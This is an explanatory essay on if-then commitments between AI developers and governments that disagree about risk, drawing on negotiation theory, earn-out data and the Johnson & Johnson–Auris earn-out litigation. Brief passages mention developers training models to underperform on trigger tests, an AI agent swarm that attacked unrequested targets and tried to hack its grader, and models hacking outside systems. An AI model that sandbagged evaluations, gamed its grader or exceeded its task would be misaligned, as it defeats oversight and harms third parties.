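# Contingent commitments between AI developers and governments that disagree about risk

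## How two sides that disagree about the future can still make a deal

A contingent commitment is a promise to do something only if a stated event occurs. Under a fire insurance policy, for example, the insurer owes nothing unless the house burns. In AI policy the usual form is the if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must put stated safeguards in place or halt. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, disagree with governments and with one another about how likely such events are and how soon they might come. They can still agree to a contingent commitment, because it protects those who fear the event if it happens, and a party that thinks the event unlikely expects the promise to require little of it.

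A contingent commitment has five parts. The trigger is the event or measured value that activates the obligation. The metric is the quantity or test for deciding whether the trigger has occurred, and the adjudicator is the person or body that decides. The obligation is what the promising party must then do, and the remedy is what the other party can claim if it doesn't.

The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* describes a builder who insists that two months is enough to add a room, and owners who doubt it. The owners offer a 5% bonus for finishing on time and charge a 5% penalty for delay, terms the builder should welcome if two months was an honest estimate. The example doesn't say who would judge whether the work was finished. A reader who commented on the article had used a more careful contract in a similar situation, with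 exact plans, an independent inspection to settle what "completion" meant, and a penalty of $250 for each late day. The payment can also vary with the outcome. Ankura's *Agree to Disagree*, a consultancy's review of joint-venture contracts, describes a deal in which the oil company Eni owed its partner $20 million if a refinery unit started up by a set date, with the sum shrinking to zero as the delay grew. A sliding scale like that reduces the amount of money that depends on any single measurement.

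### Where the gain comes from

The negotiation scholars Lax and Sebenius think that bargainers put too much effort into finding common ground, and that many of the gains they overlook come from their differences. In one of their examples, an entrepreneur expects her company to grow fast, but a buyer who likes the company doubts that it will, and no single price suits both. So the buyer pays a fixed sum now and a further sum only if the company performs, which is called an earn-out. The seller values the later sum at nearly its full amount because she expects to collect it, while the buyer values it at much less. Lax and Sebenius trace the first systematic treatment of the idea to Sebenius's work from 1980 and 1984.

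The same reasoning applies to a safeguard. In an invented example, a government wants a developer to adopt a safeguard that costs the developer 100. The safeguard is worth 150 to the government if a dangerous capability appears and nothing otherwise. The government gives the capability a 40% chance of appearing and the developer gives it 5%, so their forecasts differ by 35 percentage points.

Suppose first that the government demands the safeguard unconditionally. The developer is certain to pay 100, and the government expects a benefit of 0.40 × 150 = 60. Even by the government's own estimate, the safeguard costs more than it is worth, so the government would not pay enough to cover the developer's cost. Now suppose the duty applies only if the capability appears. The government still expects a benefit of 60, because the safeguard is useful only in that case. The developer's expected cost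 falls to 0.05 × 100 = 5.

Both sides expect to gain if the government gives something worth between 5 and 60 in return. Suppose it offers faster permits for a data centre, which cost it 30 and are worth 30 to the developer. The developer expects to gain 25 (30 minus the 5 it thinks its commitment will cost), and the government expects to gain 30 (the 60 it thinks the commitment is worth, minus 30).

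Write g for the government's probability, d for the developer's, B for the benefit and C for the cost. The expected gains of the two sides then add up to gB − dC, which is 55 here, and the sum splits into two pieces:

gB − dC = g(B − C) + (g − d)C = 20 + 35

The 20 is what the safeguard would be worth, net of its cost, if both sides accepted the government's forecast. The 35 exists only because they disagree. If the developer's forecast is right, only 2.5 comes from the safeguard and 52.5 comes from the disagreement.

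This holds only if a safeguard adopted after the trigger works as well as one in place from the start, and some do not. For example, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot undo an earlier theft. If late adoption cut the benefit from 150 to 60, the government's expected value would drop to 24, less than the 30 it gave up.

Lawrence Susskind of MIT, whose book the Harvard article draws on, adds that the parties settle in advance what each outcome will require, so a surprise does not force them to renegotiate. Negotiators still often miss the chance to make such agreements. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that people build contingent agreements when they explore their differences thoroughly as a shared problem, and that they are less likely to explore them this way when their concern for the relationship and their sense of accountability are out of balance.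 Officials and executives who negotiate under press scrutiny seem likely to have that imbalance.

### When the developer is the more alarmed side

If the forecasts were swapped, with the developer estimating 40% and the government 5%, the conditional safeguard would have an expected cost of 40 to the developer and an expected benefit of only 7.5 to the government, so no price would suit both. An alarmed developer may still adopt the safeguard for its own reasons, but the government will not pay for it.

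A developer that fears the capability and holds back alone loses ground to rivals that press on. Only a government can solve that problem, by promising binding rules on all firms that take effect if the capability appears. Suppose, using the same numbers as before, that if the capability appears, the rules are worth 150 to the developer and the government loses 100 in growth and political trouble. The developer puts the chance of that at 40% and so values the promise at 60, while the government puts it at 5% and so expects to lose only 5. This time the government is the side that expects to give up little by making a promise, and the developer can offer in return something it can deliver today, such as access for outside evaluators.

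The party that thinks the trigger is less likely should take on the obligation. A government's promise is weaker than a company's in one respect, because ministers cannot bind the next legislature. A statute that already contains the trigger is therefore much more valuable than a pledge to pass one later.

### What a willing counterparty reveals

In practice, one side may know more than the other, although we have so far treated both forecasts as fixed and beyond argument. For example, the developer may forecast 5% because it has seen test results that the government has not.

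Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that private information alone gives rational traders no reason to trade. They assumed that traders are averse to risk, start from a position that no trade could improve for everyone, and agree on how to interpret new evidence, though their initial opinions may differ. Each trader then learns something privately. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and acceptable to all (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end), nobody strictly gains from it, and traders who are strictly averse to risk do not trade.

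In the worked example, two people bet a dollar on whether A or B will happen. There are five possible signals, and neither person sees exactly which one occurred.

| Signal | Probability, with A | Probability, with B | First trader sees | Second trader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
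| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The first trader wins the bet if A happens, and the second wins if B happens. Suppose the signal is 3. The first trader knows only that it is 3 or 4, and so considers A twice as likely as B. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3, and so considers B twice as likely as A, which means both want to bet.

Each trader should reconsider, because the other's willingness to bet reveals something about the signal. The second trader would never bet on seeing signal 1, where A is very likely. So if the first trader sees "1 or 2" and the second is willing to bet, the signal must be 2, which makes B the three-to-one favourite, and the first trader should refuse. By the same reasoning, the second trader should refuse on seeing "4 or 5". The first trader has actually seen "3 or 4", and the second's willingness to bet rules out 4. The signal must then be 3, where the odds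 are even, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly would refuse. The economist Milton Harris called this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

A government should likewise treat a developer's signature as evidence about the risk. At a price of 30, the government comes out ahead only if the chance of the capability is above 20% (30 ÷ 150). If a well-informed developer signs eagerly, the government should lower its 40% estimate, and may have to lower it below 20%. Guhan Subramanian of Harvard similarly warns that the owners in the building example may doubt the deadline merely because they are ill-informed, and end up paying a bonus for nothing.

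The inference can also be useful. Lax and Sebenius note that a seller's readiness to accept an earn-out may give the buyer confidence to go ahead. Similarly, a developer that accepts the safeguard duty in return for a concession worth 10, and means to honour it, shows that it puts the chance below 10%, which a press statement would not show.

The theorem doesn't rule out the safeguard deal either, because it assumes that the parties start from a position no trade could improve, and they don't. If the capability appears, a safeguard that costs 100 provides protection worth 150, which is a reason to deal whatever anyone privately knows. The theorem mainly casts doubt on the part of the gain that comes from disagreement.

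### What changes after signing

A contract changes the behavior of the people under it, which economists call moral hazard. Once the developer owes 100 if the trigger fires, it has reason to spend up to 100 to keep the trigger from firing. It might choose not to build the capability, which the government would welcome. But it might also test less often, or train the model to do badly on the test that counts, so that the capability appears without firing the trigger. Ankura advises avoiding terms in which one party's payout depends on the other party's conduct, or else adding protection against bad faith. Such terms are hard to avoid with AI, since the developer controls the model and usually many of the tests. In the reversed case, the government has the same temptation, because it can delay declaring that the capability has appeared.

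The parties also cannot list every case in advance. Economic theorists once disputed how much this matters. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that people who cannot describe future events may still foresee how much those events will be worth to them, and can therefore design a contract that gets each side to report truthfully after the event. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied that such contracts work by threatening outcomes that both sides would rather avoid, and that parties who are free to renegotiate will do so instead of accepting those outcomes. In Hart and Moore's model, as the number of possibilities grows, the best available contract becomes barely better than no contract.

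Even plain commercial targets can lead to disputes. When Marks & Spencer bought half of Ocado's retail business in 2019, it paid £562 million up front and agreed to pay about £190 million more if the venture met performance targets. After the venture missed them, Marks & Spencer argued that the second payment was all or nothing, while Ocado argued that the contract allowed the targets to be adjusted and that the partners' later joint decisions called for an adjustment.

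AI events are much harder to specify than grocery sales. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. An if-then commitment about one model's skill in biology would not have covered this incident.

### Agreement that rests on incompatible beliefs

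Even if the deal were perfectly drafted and nobody gamed the trigger, it might not be a good one. Economists usually call a trade an improvement if someone prefers it and nobody objects. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014) that this standard loses much of its appeal when the parties agree only because they hold beliefs that cannot all be true.

In the first of two hypothetical deals, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and each bets a dollar. Both like the bet, but one of them must be wrong, and no single probability would make both of them want it. In the second deal, Agnes, a computer scientist, has an idea for a company that would net $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but will not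 risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, puts the chance at 30% and invests the million in return for half the profit. Agnes and Barry disagree more than Ann and Bill do, but they would still want their deal if both accepted Agnes's 90%, because it moves risk to the person more willing to carry it.

This gives a two-part test. Everyone the deal affects must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one probability such that, if they all held it, they would all still prefer the deal. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreement that fails the second part "spurious unanimity".

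At a price of 30, the safeguard deal benefits both signatories under any shared probability between 20% and 30%. At 25%, for example, the government gains 7.5 and the developer 5. The deal would fail this test if the safeguard were worth only 80 when the capability appears but still cost 100. The government would then expect 32 from the conditional duty and the developer would still expect to pay 5, so both would sign at a price of 20. But the government gains only if the chance is above 25%, and the developer only if it is below 20%, so they can't both gain under any shared forecast. If the capability does appear, the developer will spend 100 on protection worth 80. Because a wide forecast gap can lead both sides to agree to a wasteful duty, it is worth asking whether any proposed safeguard would justify its cost if triggered.

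The objection is stronger when the people who would be harmed have no say in the deal. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone defending an individual's right to bet on their own beliefs, though they don't share this view. But they can't imagine the same defence for an institution that manages other people's money, such as a pension fund that justifies poor returns by adopting, on its members' behalf, a more optimistic belief than the market's. A government that settles for a late or weak safeguard because its officials think the capability unlikely is like that fund, except that it is risking the public's safety. Since the test covers everyone whose outcome the deal would change, it has to include the public as well as the signatories.

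Some critics consider the test too permissive because it accepts any shared probability, even one that nobody holds. Under a rival standard from Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong, only beliefs between those of the parties count. Gilboa and colleagues answer that when people disagree, at least some of them are wrong, and all of them may be. Gilboa and Samuelson, two of the test's inventors, suggest in a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, that the test may be too narrow for parties who face ambiguity and so cannot settle on one probability. That seems to fit AI risk, where a government's 40% would be a guess with a wide margin of error.

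### The forecasts on record in 2026

Public forecasts of AI risk are usually warnings, sometimes with dates, and rarely probabilities. Amodei's are among the most specific. In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he thought AI might be more capable than everyone within one to two years, and he saw a serious risk, over a few years, of a major biological attack that could cause millions of casualties. He also worried that governments were vastly underestimating what could go wrong. By September he was writing that AI had begun to build its own successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned AI swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

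Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI risk as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster and says the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. If he's right, the probability used in a contingent commitment depends partly on the commitment itself, which makes it harder to put a number on the risk. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the November essay alongside a delay in the company's next training run. Amodei is also far from the most alarmed person in the debate. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reads him as believing that good choices at home could make the risk very small, and replies that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown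 and probably an international agreement.

The US government has sounded more optimistic. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the message of the safety accord that President Trump and the AI companies concluded in September as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology. His AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". In the same week, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers routinely list remote dangers in a prospectus, so the warning deserves less weight than Amodei's dated forecasts, but it is consistent with them.

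Anthropic is plainly more alarmed than Washington. This reverses the roles in the example, so Washington is the side that can make a promise it expects it probably won't have to keep. But officials' optimism is a policy stance as much as a forecast, and White House officials who praise self-policing in public may privately put the danger above 5%.

OpenAI probably also expects more risk than Washington does, though the gap is smaller and less certain. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, as Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman's statement suggests that OpenAI considers the risk high, but the executives' reported conduct suggests that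 they considered it low.

Britain's government sounds much more like the worried developers. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself "without human direction", according to Self's *Burnham* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he urges nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. His technical advisers at the UK's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

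Anthropic is perhaps more alarmed than London too, if only because Amodei has put dates and damages on record and Burnham has not. Google DeepMind and London barely differ. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reposted Burnham's statement and called human oversight and adaptable safety standards essential as AI development speeds up, according to 凤凰网's *AI或逼近自我进化临界点，英国首相划出红线，谷歌DeepMind CEO表态支持* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. Judging by the same remarks, Hassabis is also mildly more worried than Washington, which is optimistic. Where forecasts nearly coincide, as DeepMind's and London's do, the term (g − d)C in the arithmetic above is close to zero, so the safeguard alone has to justify a contingent commitment.

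## Earn-outs in company takeovers, and the Auris dispute

In an invented example of an earn-out, a company is waiting for regulators to approve its main product. The company is worth 160 to its owner with the approval and 60 without it. She puts the chance of approval at 70%, so she won't sell for less than 130. The company would be worth more to a larger firm, 180 with the approval and 80 without, but that firm puts the chance at only 20% and won't pay more than 100. No fixed price suits both. If the buyer pays 80 at closing and another 80 on approval, the seller expects to receive 136 and the buyer expects to pay 96, so both can accept the deal.

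At closing, the buyer takes control of the business and from then on sets the budget, assigns the staff and deals with the regulator. SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents selling shareholders after takeovers, notes that sellers usually can't see how the business is doing unless the contract entitles them to reports. The buyer also owes the later payment, so it faces the same moral hazard as the developer in the safeguard deal.

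An earn-out can discourage a buyer from doing work that would otherwise be worthwhile. In the takeover example, approval adds 100 to the value of the business but obliges the buyer to pay the seller 80. Suppose a clinical trial costing 15 would raise the chance of approval from 20% to 70%. An owner with no earn-out to pay would run the trial, because a 50-point increase in the chance of gaining 100 is worth 50. The buyer keeps only 20 of that 100, so the trial is worth 10 to it, which is less than the trial costs, and it does better by skipping it. Sellers try to prevent this with an efforts clause, which states how hard the buyer must try to bring about the trigger event. Some also negotiate binding budgets or named teams.

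### When an earn-out helps

A seller's readiness to accept an earn-out can reassure the buyer, as Lax and Sebenius noted. *Earnouts in Corporate Acquisitions* (2018) reports that financial economists suggest this is because the same terms would cost the seller of a bad company too much. Suppose the buyer in the example also offers a plain 98 in cash. A seller who privately knows that her product has a 20% chance expects only 96 from the earn-out package, so she takes the cash. A seller with good reason to believe the chance is 70% expects 136 and takes the earn-out. The buyer can then raise its forecast to 70%, which makes the company worth 150 to it.

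This works only if the seller trusts the buyer to make the effort. Without the trial, her product's chance drops to 20% however good it is. If she expects the buyer to skip it, the package is worth 96 to her and she keeps the company. An earn-out therefore helps most when the seller knows more than the buyer about the business and something restrains the buyer after closing.

Real contracts seem to reflect both concerns. In *Earnouts*, Cain, Denis and Denis (2011) found that earn-outs in acquisition agreements vary widely in the size of the payment, the measure of performance and the period covered. They concluded that the parties design the terms to limit the costs of uncertain valuation. The working-paper version also linked the terms to the target's growth opportunities and to how closely the buyer would integrate the target with its own business. Integration matters because a business's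 performance is hard to measure once its staff and products are mixed with the buyer's.

### How often earn-outs pay

Earn-outs are common, though their use has probably not risen steadily. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) reports that 24% of 2025 takeovers of private companies outside life sciences included one, compared with 17% from 2014 to 2022. But the firm's *M&A Undisclosed Liability Claims and Earnout Achievement* (2025) shows a peak of 33% in 2023 and a fall to 22% the next year. Business Law Today's *Announcing the ABA's 2025 Private Target Mergers & Acquisitions Deal Points Study* also reports a decline, from 26% in the American Bar Association's 2023 study to 18% in its 2025 study. The share is much higher for drug and biotechnology companies, where 78% of 2025 takeovers in the SRS Acquiom data had an earn-out or milestones.

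Most earn-out money never reaches the sellers. SRS Acquiom's *2024 M&A Claims Insights Report* (2024) covers 100 takeovers outside life sciences in which an earn-out had come due, with more than $3.6 billion at stake. Buyers paid something in 59% of the deals, but they paid only 21% of the total maximum across all the deals. The average deal paid 35% of its maximum and the median deal 14%. The 35% average is higher than the overall 21%, so the larger earn-outs must have paid a smaller share of their maximum than the smaller ones.

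Sellers disputed 28% of these earn-outs in writing. They won a higher payment in 17% of those disputes, or about five deals. Courts or arbitrators issued a final judgment on 3% of all the earn-outs. The sample leaves out disputes that were still open, so the true dispute rate is probably higher.

Results for life sciences milestones are no better. Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise* covers 128 drug-company takeovers with 609 milestones due by mid-2025. The companies met 136 and missed 443, and 30 were pending. Buyers had paid $6.5 billion of the $34.8 billion due, mostly on the ten best deals, according to BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008*.

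A buyer agrees to an earn-out because it doubts the target, and these numbers suggest that buyers have usually been closer to the truth than sellers who counted on full payment. The numbers don't show that buyers cheat, since most experimental drugs fail whatever their owner does. They also don't distinguish those failures from cases where the buyer gave a product too little money or effort.

### A deadline missed by five weeks

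Shareholders of listed companies can receive a contingent value right, a similar promise of more money if a stated event occurs. The number of deals with such rights rose from 7 in 2024 to 27 in 2025, according to Deal Point Data figures reported by Mondaq. The contingent part can be most of the price. When Eli Lilly bought Adverum, for example, it paid $3.56 a share in cash and promised up to $8.91 more.

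The best-known failure of such a right followed Bristol Myers Squibb's purchase of the drug company Celgene in 2019. Bristol Myers Squibb promised Celgene's shareholders a further $9 a share if US regulators approved three drugs by set deadlines. Regulators approved two in time, but they approved the third, a cancer therapy known as liso-cel, on 5 February 2021, after its deadline of 31 December 2020. The holders received nothing, although Bristol Myers Squibb ended up with all three drugs on the market. They alleged in court that the company had not tried hard enough to meet the deadline.

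A date is about the easiest trigger to check, and nobody disputed when the approval came. But the deadline was a proxy for the value of the drugs, which a five-week delay changed little. This is a trigger error, because the trigger did not fire even though the event it stood for had happened. If the payment had shrunk with each week of delay, as in Eni's refinery deal, the holders would have lost a small part of their money instead of all of it.

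### What Johnson & Johnson promised for Auris

The Auris dispute shows many of the ways an earn-out can go wrong. In February 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion at closing and up to $2.35 billion in later payments. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) recounts how the two companies reached this agreement.

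J&J was losing sales of surgical instruments because hospitals that bought the leading surgical robot, Intuitive's da Vinci, also bought Intuitive's instruments. J&J was developing its own robot, Verb, but the project was badly behind schedule. Auris had two robots. Monarch steered a thin, flexible scope through the airways to reach growths in the lung, and iPlatform was a six-armed operating-room robot designed to compete with da Vinci.

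Much of Auris's value depended on approvals it didn't yet have, so J&J offered to pay for them as they came. The $2.35 billion was tied to ten milestones: eight clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the largest worth $400 million, and two sales targets. Auris's leaders feared that J&J would treat iPlatform as a competitor to Verb, so they accepted these terms only on the condition that J&J commit to working hard to advance the Auris robots after closing.

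That commitment became the efforts clause, which required J&J to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach each regulatory milestone. The contract defined these as the efforts J&J usually gave to "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. Lawyers call this an inward-facing standard because it measures the buyer's efforts against its own conduct, not the industry's. J&J's only product fitting that description was an orthopaedic robot called Velys. J&J could consider ten factors in setting its efforts, including safety, the difficulty of getting approval and expected profit. Another term barred it from acting with the intention of avoiding a payment, or from considering the cost of a payment in its decisions.

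### The contest with Verb

Within days of closing, J&J tested iPlatform against Verb in an exercise it called Project Manhattan. Over 25 days, eight surgeons tried seven demanding procedures on both robots. Auris had built its schedule around much simpler operations, and it had to pull more than 80 people off that work to get an early prototype ready for comparison with a more mature machine. The engineers patched the software in a hurry and left the program further behind.

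iPlatform won, and J&J then combined the two projects anyway. More than 200 Verb employees moved onto the iPlatform team, and within a year every engineer from iPlatform's original clinical engineering group had left. J&J's own planning documents had predicted that combining the robots would add a year's delay.

One exchange among J&J's executives resembles the invented example above. The chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot had a lower valuation than the two separate ones. The chief financial officer replied that the model still assumed J&J would pay every milestone in full, and that the figure improved once one considered what would happen to the contingent payment. Gorsky approved the combination.

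J&J also abandoned Auris's plan to begin with procedures such as gallbladder removal. Robot makers normally seek clearance for a basic machine that does simple operations, then add harder ones. J&J instead insisted on a gastric bypass, which Auris had already judged unachievable in 2021. J&J had commercial reasons, since a more capable machine would compete better with da Vinci. It never submitted iPlatform for approval, and it dropped the robot by the end of 2021. None of the ten milestones was met, and J&J paid nothing beyond the original $3.4 billion.

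### How the approval route closed

Each regulatory milestone required a "510(k) premarket notification", the FDA's quickest route for a device of low or moderate risk. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A device with no suitable equivalent can go through De Novo review, which usually takes longer and requires more data.

In August 2019, four months after the takeover closed, the FDA told the companies that first-generation surgical robots like iPlatform could no longer use the 510(k) pathway. In January 2020 it confirmed that these robots could use De Novo review instead. J&J's regulatory staff expected the change to make no significant difference in timing. They projected a delay of about 60 days, and Auris had built a five-month cushion into the schedule for the first milestone.

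In public, J&J treated the change as the end of the earn-out. In April 2020 it cut the value of all the milestones on its books to zero, citing the FDA's decision in an internal memo. This produced a gain of about $984 million for the quarter. Two months later it replaced the staff bonuses for reaching the contract's milestones with a single bonus for a more loosely defined approval by a later date.

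Fortis Advisors, which represented Auris's former shareholders, sued that October. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, held a ten-day trial in January 2024. Vice Chancellor Lori Will then found for Fortis on most points and awarded more than $1 billion.

### Whether the court should have filled the gap

For the first milestone, Will had to decide what a buyer owes when the only route named in the contract becomes unavailable through no fault of the buyer. Will applied the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which is part of every contract under Delaware law. Judges use the duty in two ways. If a contract gives one party discretion over something central, that party must use it reasonably and in good faith. If an event occurs that the parties could not have foreseen and did not provide for, a judge may supply the term they would have agreed on. Will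 supplied a term requiring J&J to seek De Novo clearance and treat it as equal to 510(k).

Fortis defended this by appealing to what the parties had wanted, which was a robot that J&J could legally sell. At signing, 510(k) looked like the only logical way to get there. When the FDA announced in November 2018 that it would modernize the 510(k) program, Auris asked whether iPlatform could still use it, and the FDA said that the route remained appropriate. For iPlatform, the new route added little time or expense, because the FDA had already asked for extensive clinical data under the old one. If the court refused to fill the gap, J&J would escape a $400 million obligation because of a change in procedure that its own staff had considered manageable.

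J&J replied that the contract had no gap, because it repeatedly referred to 510(k) and De Novo review already existed when the parties signed. J&J also said there was no evidence that it would have agreed to pursue the more demanding De Novo review at the same price. It argued that De Novo applications in general succeed about half the time, compared with 84–86% for 510(k).

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court agreed with J&J on this point. It reasoned that the parties had chosen a specific trigger, "510(k) premarket notification", when they could have written "regulatory approval" or added "or any successor or alternative pathway". They had also foreseen that regulators might change course, since the contract let J&J adjust its efforts in light of "developments from the FDA". The FDA had also warned Auris in October 2018 that 510(k) might be unavailable for iPlatform because the robot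 differed from earlier machines.

The court relied on an older dispute over mobile phones. A partnership agreement had barred one partner from competing in "Cellular Service", which the agreement defined by the licences that existed at the time. Regulators later created a new class of licence for a rival kind of mobile service, and the other partners asked the court to extend the ban to it. The court refused, even though nobody had specifically foreseen the new licences. In the Auris case, the court reasoned that the sellers had a weaker case than those partners because the alternative route already existed when they signed.

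Fortis's best evidence was that everyone had expected 510(k) to be available, but the court took this to show only that a change was unlikely. The test is whether a reasonable party could have foreseen the change, even as a remote possibility. If so, the party that wanted protection had to bargain for it before signing.

The sellers had the better argument about the purpose of the deal. A strict reading of the contract gave J&J a windfall on the first milestone, and the trial court's findings about time and cost make it doubtful that J&J would have demanded a much lower price for broader wording. But the court also had to consider how its ruling would affect other contracts. A judge who adds a missing term has to guess what the other side would have charged for it, and almost any party that loses money on a contract can later point to an event the contract didn't mention. If courts refuse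 to fill foreseeable gaps, both sides can at least agree on a price knowing which terms will apply.

The rule burdens parties in fast-changing fields, where almost any change is foreseeable in outline. In *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, Weinstein, Richter and colleagues at the law firm Fried Frank acknowledge that nobody can write a term for every development they could foresee. They advise covering those that are fairly likely or would do great damage. They also think the case could be read more narrowly, because Auris and J&J had known of the risk and chosen not to address it. A court might be more willing to help parties who had never thought of the change. But the opinion gives little support for this reading, since it excludes developments that the parties "simply failed to consider".

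### What the court upheld

J&J still lost most of the appeal. Once iPlatform had De Novo clearance for one kind of operation, it could serve as its own point of comparison, and J&J could use 510(k) for all the others. The later milestones were therefore still achievable, so the efforts clause applied to them. To reach them, J&J would have had to seek De Novo clearance first. The court had refused to imply a duty to take that step for the first milestone, but J&J's express promise to try to reach the later ones protected the sellers.

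J&J argued that, under the ten factors, the promise left it free to make ordinary business judgments about profit, competition and risk. On that reading, Project Manhattan was a fair test of the robot's quality and the gastric bypass was a sensible commercial choice. The court rejected this reading because it would have made the word "priority" meaningless. J&J had never made Velys compete against another robot, merged its team with another or changed the team's bonuses, so it couldn't call such treatment its usual practice for a priority device. The factors allowed J&J to choose among reasonable ways of reaching the milestones, but not to put other goals ahead of them.

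J&J did have some freedom within those limits. One milestone required clearance for Monarch to destroy lung tissue using a J&J catheter, whose approval had run into trouble. J&J tried unsuccessfully to persuade the FDA that no further trials were needed, lost time and missed the deadline. The trial court still found its efforts reasonable because J&J had been trying to reach the milestone, even though its approach turned out badly.

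The same milestone led to the finding of fraud. In a call on 24 January 2019, Gorsky told Auris's founder, Frederic Moll, that the $100 million payment for it was so certain that J&J regarded it as effectively part of the upfront price. Seven weeks earlier, a patient in J&J's study of the catheter had died, and the FDA had opened an investigation that threatened a long delay. J&J's deal team had learned of this ten days before the call, but Auris learned of it only after the deal closed.

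J&J argued that Gorsky believed what he told Moll, and pointed to internal analyses that still gave the milestone an 85% chance. The court held that reckless indifference to the truth was enough for fraud. It also rejected a defence based on the contract's limits on remedies after closing. Only J&J had promised not to rely on statements made outside the contract, so Auris was free to rely on what Gorsky said. A negotiator who quotes a probability to the other side while withholding the main reason to doubt it therefore takes a legal risk, even if the number is an honest estimate.

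The damages also depended on forecasts. Nobody could know whether iPlatform would have won its clearances if J&J had tried properly, so Will multiplied each missed payment by the chance of approval the parties had assumed at the time of the deal, blending the two sides' estimates. The Supreme Court upheld this method.

| Milestone | Maximum payment | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPlatform: first two abdominal procedures | $400 million | End of 2021 | $300 million at trial (75%), reversed on appeal |
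| iPlatform: four wider groups of procedures | $150 million each | End of 2023 | $120 million each (80%), upheld |
| Either robot: a procedure inside the digestive tract | $150 million | End of 2023 | $120 million (80%), upheld |
| Monarch: urinary-tract procedures | $100 million | End of 2020 | No breach |
| Monarch: destroying diseased tissue | $100 million | End of 2022 | No breach of the efforts clause, but about $61 million for fraud, upheld |
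| Robot sales of $575 million | $500 million | End of 2022 | Nothing |
| Robot sales of $1.65 billion | $500 million | End of 2024 | Nothing |

In another Delaware case, described in Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025*, a buyer had abandoned a product that could have earned the sellers $800 million, and the court again weighted each milestone by its probability. This method is fair to both sides in hindsight, but it only weakly deters sabotage. A buyer that tries to reach a $150 million milestone with an 80% chance of success expects to pay $120 million. If it sabotages the milestone instead, it pays the same $120 million plus interest and legal fees if the sellers sue and win, and nothing if they don't. Under this method, the disagreement over forecasts that made the deal possible can also become a dispute over damages, with each side's old internal estimates as evidence.

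The case ended on 26 January 2026, two weeks after the appeal, when the Court of Chancery entered a final judgment of about $811 million on terms the two sides had agreed, according to Fortis's law firm, Selendy Gay (2026). The upheld damages were about $661 million, so most of the rest must be interest. Without the interest, Auris's shareholders recovered 28% of the maximum earn-out. This came nearly seven years after they signed, and after a lawsuit with 1.5 million documents and 78 days of depositions.

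### Drafting advice after the ruling

Much of the lawyers' advice concerns the efforts clause. Weinstein and colleagues suggest naming the products to be used for comparison, because a label such as "priority" can lead to disputes over what it covers. They also recommend that the contract state whether any list of discretionary factors can override the main standard, and show how the standard applies in a few hypothetical situations. They add that buyers should review the contract before changing the budget, bonuses or reporting lines of a team whose product is subject to an earn-out.

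Holmes, Halper and colleagues, in *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, warn buyers against giving up on later milestones after an early setback. J&J came to owe most of the money because it did this. Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) notes that appeal judges rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, so the trial often decides these disputes. Auris won largely because J&J's internal documents recorded what its executives had been thinking. An outsider with no right to see such documents, and no court to order their release, would have had much less evidence.

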